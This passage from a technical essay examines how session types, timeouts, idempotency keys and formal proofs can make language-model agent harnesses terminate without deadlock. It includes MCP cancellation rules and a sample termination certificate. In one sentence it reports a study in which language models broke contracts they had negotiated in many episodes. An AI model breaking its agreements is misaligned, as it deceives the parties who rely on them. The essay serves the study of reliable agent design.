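A program can avoid these defaults by attaching a handler to a particular communication. For example, the seller can switch to another payment provider if the bank cancels.

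The default for labels could lead an agent to act on an answer it never received. Suppose an agent without a handler is waiting for either `refunded` or `refused` when the tool cancels. If `refunded` comes last in the order, the agent continues as if the refund had gone through, and may tell the customer so on another channel. Mostrous and Vasconcelos fix the branch in advance so that cancellation can't make the result depend on chance.

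They promise that sessions never deadlock, but not that sessions terminate. Their notation builds on earlier work by Vasconcelos, whose type system accepted a service that calls itself forever, so assuming termination here would be unwise.

*Exceptional Asynchronous Session Types* (Fowler, Lindley, Morris and Decova, 2019) combines cancellation with exceptions in a functional language. When code raises an exception, the language cancels every channel that the abandoned code was holding. The partner can still read messages already sent. If it tries to read another, it gets an exception too, so it never continues in a branch that nobody chose. Fowler and colleagues prove that their core language is deadlock-free and terminating.

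The third approach is Caires and Pérez's failure type, from a system in which typed processes always terminate. When a search tool signals `none`, the agent passes the signal on to everyone it was dealing with, including the customer. But the agent also drops the rest of its code, so a `timeout` label is better if the agent should try a different query.

None of these languages can detect silence. Some process has to cancel the channel, raise the exception or send `none`, and a tool whose computer has lost power can't do any of these. *Mixed Choice in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types* describes a system for several parties that assumes even more, namely that raising an exception notifies all of them instantly. For a real tool, the gateway still has to detect the timeout and cancel on the tool's behalf.

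### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol, the standard that many agents use to call tools, leaves most of this to whoever writes the client and the server. Its specification marks requirements with MUST, recommendations with SHOULD and options with MAY. The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) page, from the revision of July 2026, sets these rules:

| Behaviour | Status |
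|---|---|
| The client sets a timeout for every request | recommended |
| After a timeout, the client cancels the request and stops waiting | recommended |
| A progress message restarts the client's clock | optional |
| The client enforces a maximum timeout regardless of progress messages | recommended |
| The server treats a closed HTTP connection as a cancellation | required |
| The server stops work on a cancelled request and doesn't respond to it | recommended |
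| The client ignores a response that arrives after cancellation | recommended |
| Both parties cope with a cancellation that crosses a response | required |

Without a maximum timeout, a server can keep the client waiting forever by sending a progress message every 20 seconds if each message restarts a 30-second clock. Servers don't have to send progress messages.

A server can stay silent for a very long time without clearly breaking the specification. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of message patterns says that the server answers each request with a result or an error, but sets no deadline. After a cancellation, the recommended behaviour is to send no response. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, the July revision removed `ping`, a message for checking whether the other side was still there.

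Some older Model Context Protocol servers never respond to an opening request they don't recognise, according to the documentation of the protocol's TypeScript toolkit. If the server runs as a local program, the client treats silence as a sign that the server is old and falls back to the old way of connecting. Over HTTP, the client reports a timeout instead, because the server might be down.

For slow jobs, the protocol has an optional extension called tasks. The server replies to a tool call with a task number, and the client then keeps asking how the task is going. In the notation of the first section, and leaving out the case where the server needs more input, the client's side looks like this:

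rec P. !Get.&{working: P, completed: ?Result.end, failed: ?Error.end, cancelled: end}

Polling replaces one long wait with a series of short exchanges, but only the server can end the loop. A server that always answers `working` still follows the type. The Model Context Protocol proposal that defines tasks lets a task have a time limit, after which the client may give up on it, but the limit is optional and can change while the task runs. The client can also cancel and stop polling at any time. The server has to acknowledge the cancellation but doesn't have to stop the work. To ensure that polling ends, a harness therefore needs its own limit on the number of polls.

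Owotogbe and colleagues studied runtime faults in servers for the protocol. From 473 public repositories, they picked the 200 with the most fault reports and read candidate reports until they had 833 confirmed faults. The largest category, with 192 faults, concerned tools, including tools that never finish.

They also surveyed 55 developers of such servers. Of these, 73% had encountered faults in running tools, 44% badly set timeouts, and 29% cancellations that didn't work. In one such case, a program called a function to stop a stream of output, but the stream kept going.

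These numbers don't measure how often a tool call goes unanswered. Owotogbe and colleagues chose repositories that had many reported faults, and only about 5% of the developers they invited took part. They also claim in their abstract that the average developer had seen 20 of the 27 kinds of fault, but the percentages in their results average 44%, or about 12 kinds. The repository data date from September 2025, before the current rules.

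### A refund that may or may not have happened

If a search times out, the agent only loses an answer. Refunds are more dangerous. Suppose the agent asks for a refund of $40 and the gateway sends `timeout`. Any of these might have happened:

- The request never reached the tool.
- The tool crashed before paying.
- The tool paid, but its response got lost.
- The tool is slow and will pay in a minute.

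The agent sees the same label in each case. The customer may get $80 if the agent tries again, and may get nothing if it doesn't. Either way, the run can complete the protocol and still do harm. Linearity doesn't prevent this, because it limits how often the agent uses a channel, not how often the tool pays.

The usual solution is to make the call idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. "Mark this order as refunded" is already idempotent, but "pay $40" isn't. To make it idempotent, the harness can give each refund a unique key and send that key with every attempt. The tool stores the keys it receives, and if one arrives again, it returns the earlier outcome instead of paying again. It has to record the key and the payment together, since a crash between the two would bring back the original problem.

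The key has to be one of the tool's parameters. The protocol's request number can't serve as the key, because the client must resend the request under a new number if the connection breaks before the response arrives.

If the harness makes a new key for every tool call and the model requests the refund again after reading "no answer", the tool will treat the request as a second refund. Using the order number as the key prevents this, but it also blocks a legitimate second refund on the same order.

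In the Model Context Protocol, a server can use the `idempotentHint` setting to declare that a call is safe to repeat. The default is that repeating it isn't safe. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog stresses that the setting is only a hint, which a client shouldn't trust unless it trusts the server. The NSA's security guide, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that the protocol doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it.

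Tasks solve part of the problem, because a client that has the task number can reconnect and ask about the same refund. But if the response containing the number gets lost, the client can't look up the number, since the current version of tasks no longer has a way to list them.

When a call has already done something unwanted, a compensating action can sometimes make up for it. For example, an agent can cancel a hotel booking after failing to get a flight, or reclaim a duplicate refund. The compensating action can also time out, and it's only safe if the agent knows what the original call did. Reversing a refund that the tool never paid would take another $40 from the customer. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

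Types don't provide keys or compensating actions, but they can forbid a blind retry:

R = Order ⊗ &{refunded: 1, refused: 1, timeout: U_2}

U_0 = ⊕{escalate: 1}

U_(n+1) = ⊕{check: &{refunded: 1, pending: U_n, timeout: U_n}, escalate: 1}

After a timeout, the agent can check the refund's status up to twice. If the status is still unknown, the agent has to hand the case to a person. It can't send the order again in this session.

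The type checker can't verify that `check` doesn't change the account, or that the tool's answer is true. Owotogbe and colleagues found servers that returned a well-formed success message although the operation had gone wrong. The agent could also request the same refund again in a second session of type R. To prevent that, the tool has to keep a record that persists across sessions.

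## Does the guarantee hold for several agents and shared tools?

A refund tool that keeps a record across sessions probably serves more than one agent, and those agents may also talk to each other. The termination theorem can cover more than one agent and one tool because the cut rule joins two typed processes into a larger typed process. That process can be joined to another in the same way, and the theorem covers each result.

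Suppose a writer agent asks a researcher agent over channel x for a fact, and the researcher consults a critic agent over channel y before answering. One cut joins the researcher to the critic, and a second joins the writer to both. If each of the three passes the type check, the whole system terminates, and nobody has to analyse the programs together. If there are no reusable services, the bound from program size also applies to the whole system, because its number of rules (not counting cuts) is the sum of the numbers in its parts.

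### Guarantees that don't add up

Joining systems can break weaker guarantees such as lock freedom, which means that every communication eventually completes. Dal Lago and Padovani point out that a system can fail to be lock-free even if each of its channels is lock-free on its own.

For example, the researcher might send the critic one draft after another, and the critic might comment on each. Neither agent waits forever for a message on channel y. Channel x looks fine by itself too, because the researcher's code answers the writer as soon as the discussion ends. But the discussion never ends, so the writer never gets the fact. The multi-agent chats without a turn limit that Hou and colleagues found in real projects could leave other agents waiting in the same way.

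If the session on y terminates, the researcher must eventually return to x. Ciccone and colleagues cite this as one reason for proving termination rather than only progress. Deadlock freedom and termination together imply lock freedom, and composition preserves both. According to Dal Lago and Padovani, this approach also works with fair termination, although the result then depends on the fairness assumption.

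### Three agents in a ring

The disadvantage of the cut rule is that it joins two processes by exactly one channel. The network is therefore always a tree, with only one route between any two processes. Many groups of agents don't have this shape. Here are three agents in a ring, leaving out the closing signals:

planner → researcher → checker → planner

Planner = c?verdict; a!task

Researcher = a?task; b!draft

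Checker = b?draft; c!verdict

The planner waits for a verdict before it sets a task, the researcher waits for a task, and the checker waits for a draft. All three wait forever, even though each channel has one agent ready to receive and another programmed to send.

Two cuts can join the three agents in a chain. The third channel would have to connect two agents already in the chain, and no rule allows this. The earlier argument for deadlock freedom depends on having fewer channels than processes, but with three agents and three channels, each agent can wait on a different channel.

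The ring works if the planner sends the task first:

Planner = a!task; c?verdict

The linear-logic rules reject this ring as well. A developer could get around them by connecting all three agents only to a coordinator that relays their messages, because the connections then form a tree, which the rules accept. This works for the second planner, but with the first, the coordinator would have to make up a verdict to start the exchange.

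We can't simply add a rule that connects two processes by several channels at once. *Client-Server Sessions in Linear Logic* (Qian, Kavvos and Birkedal, 2020) explains that combining such a rule with one for running unconnected processes side by side makes the connectives ⊗ and ⅋ equivalent. This removes the distinction between sending and receiving a channel and leads to deadlock.

Some type systems instead give every message a priority, a number shared by its sender and receiver. Each process must handle its messages in order of increasing priority. If a, b and c are the priorities of the messages on those channels, the first ring requires c < a, a < b and b < c, which is impossible. The second requires a < b, b < c and a < c, which a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3 satisfy. Priorities rule out circular waiting but don't by themselves rule out endless loops.

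### One script for everyone

Another way to allow safe rings is to describe the whole conversation at once. A multiparty session type, or global type, is a script for all the parties:

1. The planner sends the researcher a task.
2. The researcher sends the checker a draft.
3. The checker sends the planner a verdict.

An operation called projection then extracts each party's own part:

| Party | Local type |
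|---|---|
| Planner | researcher!task. checker?verdict. end |
| Researcher | planner?task. checker!draft. end |
| Checker | researcher?draft. planner!verdict. end |

A planner that waits for the verdict first doesn't match its local type, so the type checker rejects it. The other planner passes, even though the network is a ring.

Projection doesn't always work. Suppose the planner may tell the researcher to skip the draft, in which case the checker should send a blank verdict immediately. If nobody tells the checker what the planner decided, it can't know whether to wait for a draft. *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) therefore defines projection as a partial function, which gives no result for some combinations of script and party.

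A choreography is a script that also includes the parties' computations, so projecting it produces programs instead of types. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bookshop. The buyer sends a title, the seller works out a price and sends it back, and the buyer announces whether the price is within budget. If it is, they exchange the book for the money. Each message in the script becomes a send in one program and a receive in the other, which is why choreographies are deadlock-free by construction.

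None of this makes a repeating script end. Ciccone and colleagues study a session with a buyer, a seller and a carrier:

Buyer: S = seller!{add: S, pay: end}

Seller: T = buyer?{add: T, pay: carrier!ship. end}

Carrier: seller?ship. end

The buyer can put any number of items in the cart before paying. The carrier waits for `ship`, which the seller sends only after the buyer pays, so if the buyer keeps adding items forever, the carrier never gets to act. According to Ciccone and colleagues, no earlier type system could guarantee progress for all three parties.

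Their own system guarantees fair termination. It disregards runs in which the buyer could always pay but never does, and it rejects a buyer whose code never pays. They also prove that if every session fairly terminates, so does any well-typed program built from them, even if it nests sessions or creates new ones as it runs. Participants within a session can communicate in a ring, but separate sessions must still connect in a tree.

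If a language model decides when to pay, the carrier depends on the same doubtful assumption about the model's choices. Unlike the search tool, the carrier has no channel to the buyer, so it can't detect whether the buyer is still shopping.

### ZipperGen

ZipperGen, the Python system by Bollig and colleagues, applies the idea of a single script to language-model agents. Its scripts are based on message sequence charts, an industry standard for drawing protocols, which have a vertical line for each party and an arrow for each message. ZipperGen's language adds conditions, loops and local actions, such as calls to models, tools or people. Each condition or loop has an owner, the party that decides which branch to take or whether to repeat the loop.

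The owner's decision may depend on information that the others can't see. For example, suppose A keeps tossing a coin until it lands tails, and B has to perform one step after each heads. B can't tell when to stop unless A tells it. When ZipperGen projects a script, it therefore adds a message from the owner to every other participant in the branch or loop. With these extra messages, projection always works. They would also tell the checker whether to expect a draft.

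Bollig and colleagues prove that the resulting programs are deadlock-free, and they checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. Their definition of deadlock freedom requires that any partial run can be extended to a complete one. It treats model calls as black boxes and allows a loop to exit after any number of rounds, whatever its condition computes. As with L, a program that can finish might still never do so. Bollig and colleagues state that they assume every loop terminates.

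Their main example is a medical diagnosis. Two models read a patient's notes and independently assess whether a diagnosis such as sepsis applies. If they disagree, they exchange verdicts and reasons, reconsider, and compare again. The first model's side owns the loop:

while (not agreed and trials < max_rounds)

If the models' answers still differ at the end, the result is `unknown`. With r rounds of reconsideration, the system makes 2r + 2 model calls and sends 4r + 5 messages, including the r + 1 continue-or-stop signals sent to the second model's side. A limit of five rounds allows at most 12 model calls and 25 messages.

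The limit works because `trials` starts at zero and the function `inc_trials` adds one after each round. Bollig and colleagues describe it as a property of the actions' code and data flow, "not of the abstract coordination semantics". They add that the limit doesn't guarantee that individual model calls return. If `inc_trials` mistakenly returned its input unchanged, ZipperGen's deadlock-freedom proof would still apply, but the loop could run forever if the two models' answers about sepsis never agreed.

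A developer could move the limit into the script by replacing the loop with five nested conditions, one for each round. Every run would then end if all the actions returned. As with L_n, the script gets longer with each round it allows.

ZipperGen can also let a model write the script while the system is running. By default, such a script may not contain conditions or loops, so it ends if its actions return. A small test that allowed conditions asked six older models to write a script dividing an arithmetic problem among three calculators. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run. Three models never produced a valid script. The other three produced 28 in total. The deadlock-freedom guarantee covered all 28, but only 22 gave the right answer.

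### Agents that break or rewrite the protocol

A script doesn't explain why an agent would follow it. Gopinathan and colleagues' language Pact extends choreographies with each party's choices, preferences and beliefs about the world, which turns each protocol into a game. In the bookshop example, the seller may choose any price and the buyer doesn't know the book's quality. An early solver predicts how likely the buyer is to accept each price, but Pact doesn't yet have a formal semantics. The question matters for language models, which broke contracts they had negotiated in 16–90% of episodes in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). Instructions or incentives against this reduced the range to 2.8–13.1%.

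Agents may also have reason to change a protocol. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) presents Syntropy, in which a model proposes new versions of one party's protocol and a type-based check filters them. For example, a program that combines updates from two clients can safely accept them in either order, but the system can deadlock if the program stops accepting one client's updates while the other parties continue as before. Between 95.6% and 99.5% of Syntropy's proposals were valid, depending on the model. No algorithm can decide validity in every case. As with ordinary subtyping, a valid change can remove a party's way of ending the conversation, such as `done` in L.

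### What changes when agents share a tool

So far, each channel has had only one party at each end. A tool such as a database often serves many agents, and what it does for one can affect the others. The reusable service !A doesn't capture this, because it gives every client a fresh copy. If two booking agents both want the last seat on a flight, two copies of the booking service could each sell it.

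With a single copy, the agent whose request arrives first takes the seat, so the result depends on the order of requests. This can't happen in the original system. Pérez and colleagues' proof that every run stops relies on the order of steps making no difference, so a system with shared tools needs a new proof.

Shared memory can also hide a loop. Suppose the agents share a table listing which service handles each kind of question, and a service for difficult questions looks up the entry for "difficult" and calls whatever it finds. If someone lists that same service under "difficult", it calls itself forever, even though neither the table nor the service would cause a loop alone.

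Deadlock can also return. One agent might lock a calendar and wait for the room database while another locks the database and waits for the calendar. *DPBench* (2026) tests language models on the classic version of this problem, in which philosophers around a table each need two forks to eat and share each fork with a neighbour. If they all pick up their left fork at the same time, nobody can eat because each is waiting for a fork that a neighbour holds.

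When the philosophers in DPBench acted one at a time, four of the six agents tested never deadlocked, although with so small a sample the true deadlock rate could be as high as 16%. When the philosophers acted simultaneously, a single round of messages beforehand didn't significantly help, and 26 of 30 runs still deadlocked. A standard remedy is to number the forks and have everyone pick up the lower-numbered one first. This works for the same reason priorities do, and a harness can enforce it without relying on the models to agree.

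### Three type systems for shared tools

The first approach, manifest sharing, which Balzer and Pfenning introduced in 2017, puts locking into the type. Any number of agents can hold a shared channel, but *Manifestly Phased Communication via Shared Session Types* (2021) explains that a client must acquire exclusive access before using it and release it afterwards. Between those two steps, the channel is linear. For example, an agent acquires a shared task queue, adds or removes a task, and releases the queue.

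*Towards Races in Linear Logic* (2019) notes that the client must also release the channel at the same type it had when acquired, so the next client finds the protocol at the expected point. The tool must not use linear channels, a restriction that *Ferrite* (2022) calls crucial for type safety.

These rules ensure that every agent that uses the tool follows its protocol. They don't set the order in which an agent acquires several tools, so the agents with the calendar and the room database can still deadlock. The language also allows recursion, so a well-typed program may never terminate.

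Qian and colleagues use a different construction, in which a pool of clients connects to one server. In the notation for least fixed points, and simplified slightly, the pool has type

Pool = μX. ⊕{client: A ⊗ X, empty: 1}

The pool is either empty or one client plus another pool, the same shape as L_μ, so it can contain any finite number of clients. The server handles them one at a time, in any order, and can carry information from one to the next. A booking server could therefore sell the last seat to one agent and turn the other away.

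Qian and colleagues prove that typed programs in their system don't deadlock, but they leave termination open. Padovani (2022), in *On the Fair Termination of Client-Server Sessions*, proves fair termination for a variant of the system. One of the examples is a lock:

Lock(x, z) = for the next client y on x: wait y; Lock(x, z); if no clients remain: close z

Each client holds the lock until it closes its session y. When the last client finishes, the lock signals this on z and stops. The checker rejects a server that responds to an empty pool by creating another empty pool and a new copy of itself to serve it, since this would go on forever. A server that calls itself forever passes only if it keeps accepting clients on the same channel.

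This still doesn't prove that every run stops. Padovani's proof translates programs into a logic in which clients take turns in order, and that logic has no counterpart for some steps that clients take out of order.

The strongest of the three guarantees comes from Rocha and Caires's work on shared linear state, which led to the language CLASS. *Thread and Memory-Safe Programming with CLASS* (Caires, 2025) describes cells that several processes can share. To use a cell, a process takes out its contents, which makes the others wait, and then puts something back. In one example, a cell contains 2, one process adds 1, another subtracts 1, and each prints the number it found. The program prints 2 and then either 3 or 1, depending on which process goes first.

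According to Caires, typed CLASS programs never deadlock and always terminate if they avoid an unsafe construct for general recursion. Two concurrent processes may share at most one cell or session, which keeps the tree shape and rules out the deadlock over the calendar and the room database. Caires says this restriction doesn't limit what programmers can express. For example, the calendar and the database could go into a single cell, but then an agent using only the calendar would also block anyone who needs a room.

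| Approach | Deadlock freedom | Termination |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest sharing | no | no |
| Client-server sessions | yes | fair termination, in Padovani's variant |
| Shared linear state (CLASS) | yes | yes, without general recursion |

Real databases aren't written in these languages, so the types would apply to a gateway that controls access to the database. The guarantee would then hold only if every agent went through the gateway and every database call returned.

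If an agent takes the contents of a cell and then asks a language model what to write, it holds the lock until the model answers. Other agents that need the cell have to wait, and if the call hangs, they wait forever. The harness should therefore get the model's answer first and take the cell only to make the change. Another agent may have sold the seat in the meantime, so the harness has to check that the change still makes sense. If it doesn't, the harness may have to ask the model again, and those retries need a limit too.

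## What would a certificate contain, and what would it add to a limit on turns?

A system that nests retries inside lookups, and lookups inside sessions, has many separate limits, but a customer usually wants a single total, such as "at most ten searches". In one line of work on session types, the type checker computes this total.

### Credit that travels with the messages

In *Work Analysis with Resource-Aware Session Types* (2017), Das, Hoffmann and Pfenning give each process a store of credit, which works much like the later measures of Dagnino and Padovani. Steps that count as work use up credit, and a process can send some to its partner along with a message. No step creates credit, so the total work can't exceed the credit the system starts with.

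The language Rast includes these types. ▹^r A means that the provider pays the client r units and continues as A, and ◃^r A means that the client pays. A number on the turnstile shows how much credit a process holds, so Δ ⊢^q P :: (x : A) gives P a store of q units. Three rules do most of the work:

| Action | If | then |
|---|---|---|
| pay r units (needs q ≥ r) | Δ ⊢^(q−r) P :: (x : A) | Δ ⊢^q pay x {r}; P :: (x : ▹^r A) |
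| get r units | Δ, x : A ⊢^(q+r) Q :: (z : C) | Δ, x : ▹^r A ⊢^q get x {r}; Q :: (z : C) |
| do work costing r (needs q ≥ r) | Δ ⊢^(q−r) P :: (x : A) | Δ ⊢^q work {r}; P :: (x : A) |

Das and Pfenning illustrate the idea with a queue in which every stored element is a separate process. A new element travels past all n existing ones to the end of the queue, and each of them sends two messages to pass it on. The type therefore requires the client to supply 2n units for an insertion. A deletion requires 2 units, however long the queue is.

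For the lookup protocol, suppose that each search costs the tool one unit and that the agent has to supply it:

C_0 = ⊕{done: 1}

C_(n+1) = ⊕{call: ▹^1 (Query ⊗ (Result ⊸ C_n)), done: 1}

Let w_n be the credit an agent needs to take any branch of C_n. With no lookups left it needs none, so w_0 = 0. With n+1 left, it either stops or uses one unit and continues, so w_(n+1) = 1 + w_n. This gives w_n = n, and an agent under C_10 needs ten units.

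Once calls cost credit, the type no longer has to count them. We can replace the whole family with a single recursive type:

C = ⊕{call: ▹^1 (Query ⊗ (Result ⊸ C)), done: 1}

An agent that starts with ten units can make at most ten calls under C, although C itself sets no limit. Forever and Undecided fail the check because no finite number of units covers an unlimited number of calls.

A bound on tool calls doesn't prove termination. Stall, the agent that keeps opening sessions with a helper, never makes a tool call, so it stays within any such bound. In Das and Pfenning's examples, each send counts as one unit, and a bound on that count rules out Stall too. A process that only calls itself sends nothing, so a proof of termination also has to count recursive calls.

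If every send uses one unit, the total also matches the earlier message count. For each lookup, the agent uses one unit to send the label and one to send the query, and gives the tool one unit to send the result. It then uses two units for `done` and the closing signal. The total for n lookups is 3n + 2, or 32 for ten.

Rast requires a process to use up all its credit before it closes. An agent that starts with ten units and stops after three lookups has to use up the other seven, so the checker's total is always the worst case. The probabilistic version by Das and colleagues lets a process discard leftover credit.

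Rast can also keep the counter in the type, with one definition for every n:

L[n] = ⊕{call: ?{n > 0}. Query ⊗ (Result ⊸ L[n−1]), done: 1}

Here ?{n > 0} requires the agent to prove, after sending `call`, that n is above zero; the ? does not mean "receive". At n = 0 no such proof exists, so the checker rejects the call, and the tool can mark that branch as impossible. According to *Session Types with Arithmetic Refinements* (2020), the checker tests these conditions with Cooper's algorithm, which can decide whether any statement about whole numbers that uses only addition and comparison is true.

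### A specimen certificate

A certificate for the lookup agent, with n = 10, might cover three typed programs. `Main` receives the final answer on a channel u and shows it to the user. `Look` is the adapter from earlier, with one try per move and a last model call that writes the answer. `Stub` stands between the adapter and the real search service.

Main = u?a; show(a); close u

Finish(h) = u!write(h); wait u; x.done; close x

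Look_0(h) = Finish(h)

Look_(n+1)(h) = case parse(ask(h)) {query q ⇒ x.call; x!q; x?r; Look_n(h+q+r), stop ⇒ Finish(h), unusable ⇒ Finish(h)}

Stub_0 = case x {done ⇒ wait x; close z}

Stub_(n+1) = case x {call ⇒ x?q; x!fetch(q); Stub_n, done ⇒ wait x; close z}

The functions `ask` and `write` call the model and time out after 60 seconds. On a timeout, `ask` returns an unusable reply and `write` returns a standard apology. `fetch` tries the search service up to three times, for up to 30 seconds each, and returns the text "no answer" if all three attempts fail.

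The type derivation has five steps:

1. `close u` provides 1, and `Main` receives an answer first, so · ⊢ Main :: (u : Answer ⊸ 1).
2. `x.done; close x` provides L_n for every n. `Finish` also sends an answer on u and waits for u to close, so u : Answer ⊸ 1 ⊢ Finish(h) :: (x : L_n).
3. Look_0 is `Finish`. If Look_n provides L_n, then the query branch of Look_(n+1) provides L_(n+1), and the other two branches are `Finish` again. By induction, u : Answer ⊸ 1 ⊢ Look_10(h) :: (x : L_10).
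4. Stub_0 handles the only label in L_0. If Stub_n can serve L_n, then Stub_(n+1) can serve L_(n+1), so x : L_10 ⊢ Stub_10 :: (z : 1).
5. Two cuts join the programs in a chain: · ⊢ νu.(Main ∥ νx.(Look_10(h) ∥ Stub_10)) :: (z : 1).

The certificate would then make these statements:

| Statement | Rests on |
|---|---|
| At most 10 calls and 32 messages pass on x | proof |
| If every local computation returns, x reaches its end and `Main` receives a text | proof |
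| `ask` and `write` each return within 60 seconds | clock |
| `fetch` returns within 90 seconds | clock |
| The run ends within 1,560 seconds | proof and clock |
| Parsing, display and message passing always finish, in negligible time | trust |
| The running code behaves like the typed programs | trust |
| The type checker and the termination theorem are correct | trust |
| The computer doesn't crash or go to sleep during the run | trust |
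| The model can act on the world only through these three programs | trust |

The time limit is the sum of the longest possible waits. Ten lookups, each with up to three attempts of 30 seconds, take at most 900 seconds. The model gets at most ten turns to choose a move and one to write the answer, each up to 60 seconds, which adds at most 660 seconds. The total is 1,560 seconds, or 26 minutes. If the adapter allowed three tries per move, each with its own 60 seconds, there could be 31 model calls, and the limit would rise to 2,760 seconds.

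Types alone can't guarantee a time limit in seconds. Rast has temporal types that measure time in ticks, for example one tick for each send or receive, but the type system can't make a remote service answer within a given number of ticks. The statements about clock time also depend on the program being able to abandon a call, which some libraries don't allow.

Ten calls can send up to 30 requests to the search service, because the stub may attempt each call three times. A customer who pays per request should ask for the limit on requests, which the type can express if each `call` uses three units instead of one. Retrying is reasonable here because repeating a search does no harm, but the same stub would be dangerous for refunds.

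Several changes would void the certificate:

- A new tool adds a label to L_10, so the adapter and the stub need another check, and the new tool needs its own deadline.
- An unguarded channel, such as a command line, lets the model search without going through `Stub`, and nothing counts those searches.
- A second loop outside the first can run the whole system again. If a grader may reject the answer and restart the agent, with five runs at most, the limits become 50 calls and 7,800 seconds, plus the grader's own time. If the grader may do this any number of times, there is no limit at all.

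Unlike a test report, the certificate stays valid when the model changes, because the derivation covers every reply that `ask` could return. It doesn't certify that the replies are correct, so the new model may still be worse at finding the museum's hours.

### When a counter is enough

A loop limited to ten turns, with the same timeouts, gives the same limits of 10 calls and 1,560 seconds without any linear logic. The number in L_10 is itself a counter, and the timeouts would rely on the same clocks.

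A limit on turns, combined with timeouts, is enough for one agent running one loop if its tools change nothing and it is acceptable for a session to stop partway. Many search agents meet these conditions, so their developers have little reason to use linear types.

The difference between a certificate and a turn limit appears when somebody edits the program. Suppose a developer changes the adapter to return immediately if a page says that the museum has closed for good. The loop still makes at most ten turns, but the early return skips `done`, so the stub keeps waiting with its session open. A linear type checker rejects the edit because the adapter still holds x when it returns. A careful developer would have closed the channel anyway, but the checker catches the mistake when a developer forgets.

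Timeouts also handle deadlock rather badly. If the stub waits for an access token that the adapter sends only after the first result, the wait times out. A retry and the other lookups deadlock in the same way, so the run still ends on schedule but uses its whole allowance waiting.

Some alternatives to linear typing also prove more than a counter does. One is finite-state model checking, which explores every state a system can reach. The session on x has 33 states: eleven where the agent picks a label, ten where it must send a query, ten where the tool must return a result, one where the closing signal is due, and the end. A model checker can explore these instantly. But ten such sessions running in parallel have 33^10 combined states, or about 1.5 quadrillion. Good model checkers can skip many of these, while a type checker checks each program separately.

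A ranking function assigns each state a value that falls on every trip round a loop and can't fall forever. For `Look`, the value can be the number of lookups left. With a grader around `Look`, it can be the pair (runs left, lookups left), compared in the same way as Deng and Sangiorgi's weights. Starting a new run then lowers the pair, for example from (5,0) to (4,10).

| | Counter and timeout | Model checking | Ranking function | Linear typing |
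|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | yes, by cutting the run off | yes, for a finite model | yes, even if the number of rounds depends on data | yes, without recursive types |
| Clean endings | only if the developer remembers | yes, if someone specifies them | no | yes |
| Deadlock | the wait times out | found, also in rings | no, a stuck program has stopped | ruled out, but only trees are allowed |
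| Composition | each new wait needs a limit | the numbers of states multiply | the whole system needs a new function | follows from the cut rule |
| Nested loops | the limits multiply | more states to explore | a list of counters | covered, and credit gives the total |
| Effort | minutes | building a model and keeping it up to date | finding the function | rewriting the harness in a typed language |

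A clean ending also leaves no messages unread. Padovani and Zavattaro count an orphan message, one that nobody ever reads, as a failure. A limit on turns can easily cause one by stopping the agent while a result is still on its way.

For a ring of three agents, a model checker is better because the linear rules reject even the rings that work. Types are more attractive when many programs connect in a tree and different people change them often. The biggest drawback of types is having to rewrite the harness, since developers mostly write harnesses in languages without linear session types.

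### Proofs have become cheaper

Until recently, the usual objection to a proposal like this was that the proofs would take too much work. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took experts years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes proofs that its model Claude wrote with the company Theorem about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The libraries already had 239 small test programs that feed them random input. Claude turned these tests into theorems stating that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error. Taken literally, "exits normally" implies that the program stops, which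 is the property that matters here.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts these proofs at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read them, because a small program, the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs are therefore among the best things to have a language model write, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

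A harness is harder to verify than these test programs in some ways. The proofs assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor, whereas a harness spends its time waiting for a network. The processor is becoming less of an obstacle. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a whole Linux process on x86, which is much more widely used than RISC-V. Proofs about machine code don't rely on the compiler being free of bugs, so they could reduce how much we have to take on trust when the certificate states that the running code behaves like the typed programs.

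Any proof relies on something people have to trust, but that part can be small and public. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines containing the specifications and a description of how the processor works. A certificate would likewise need to list every trusted assumption for outsiders to inspect.

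People have already used these methods on a real harness. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the company's agent toolkit into formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes for bugs and race conditions.

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, welcome this as a way to find bugs but say it doesn't show that the code is correct. The proofs are about Claude's translation of the toolkit, which might have left out an error path. They cite a benchmark in which a model asked to describe an existing program, Etcd, instead reproduced a textbook description of the algorithm Etcd uses. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but around 46% on agreement with the code.

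A proof can also establish the wrong theorem. Tolmach and Klaus describe a translator that was given the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step became provable. A proof about a harness could have the same flaw if it assumed that every model reply contains exactly one tool call and that the harness rejects all such replies. No replies would be accepted, so every statement about accepted replies would be true, including "the run ends after one message".

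An easy partial remedy is to run the translation and the original on the same generated inputs and compare their behavior. For a harness, the inputs would be sequences of model replies and tool results, including late, empty and malformed ones. This catches some of the mistakes but doesn't prove that the two agree.

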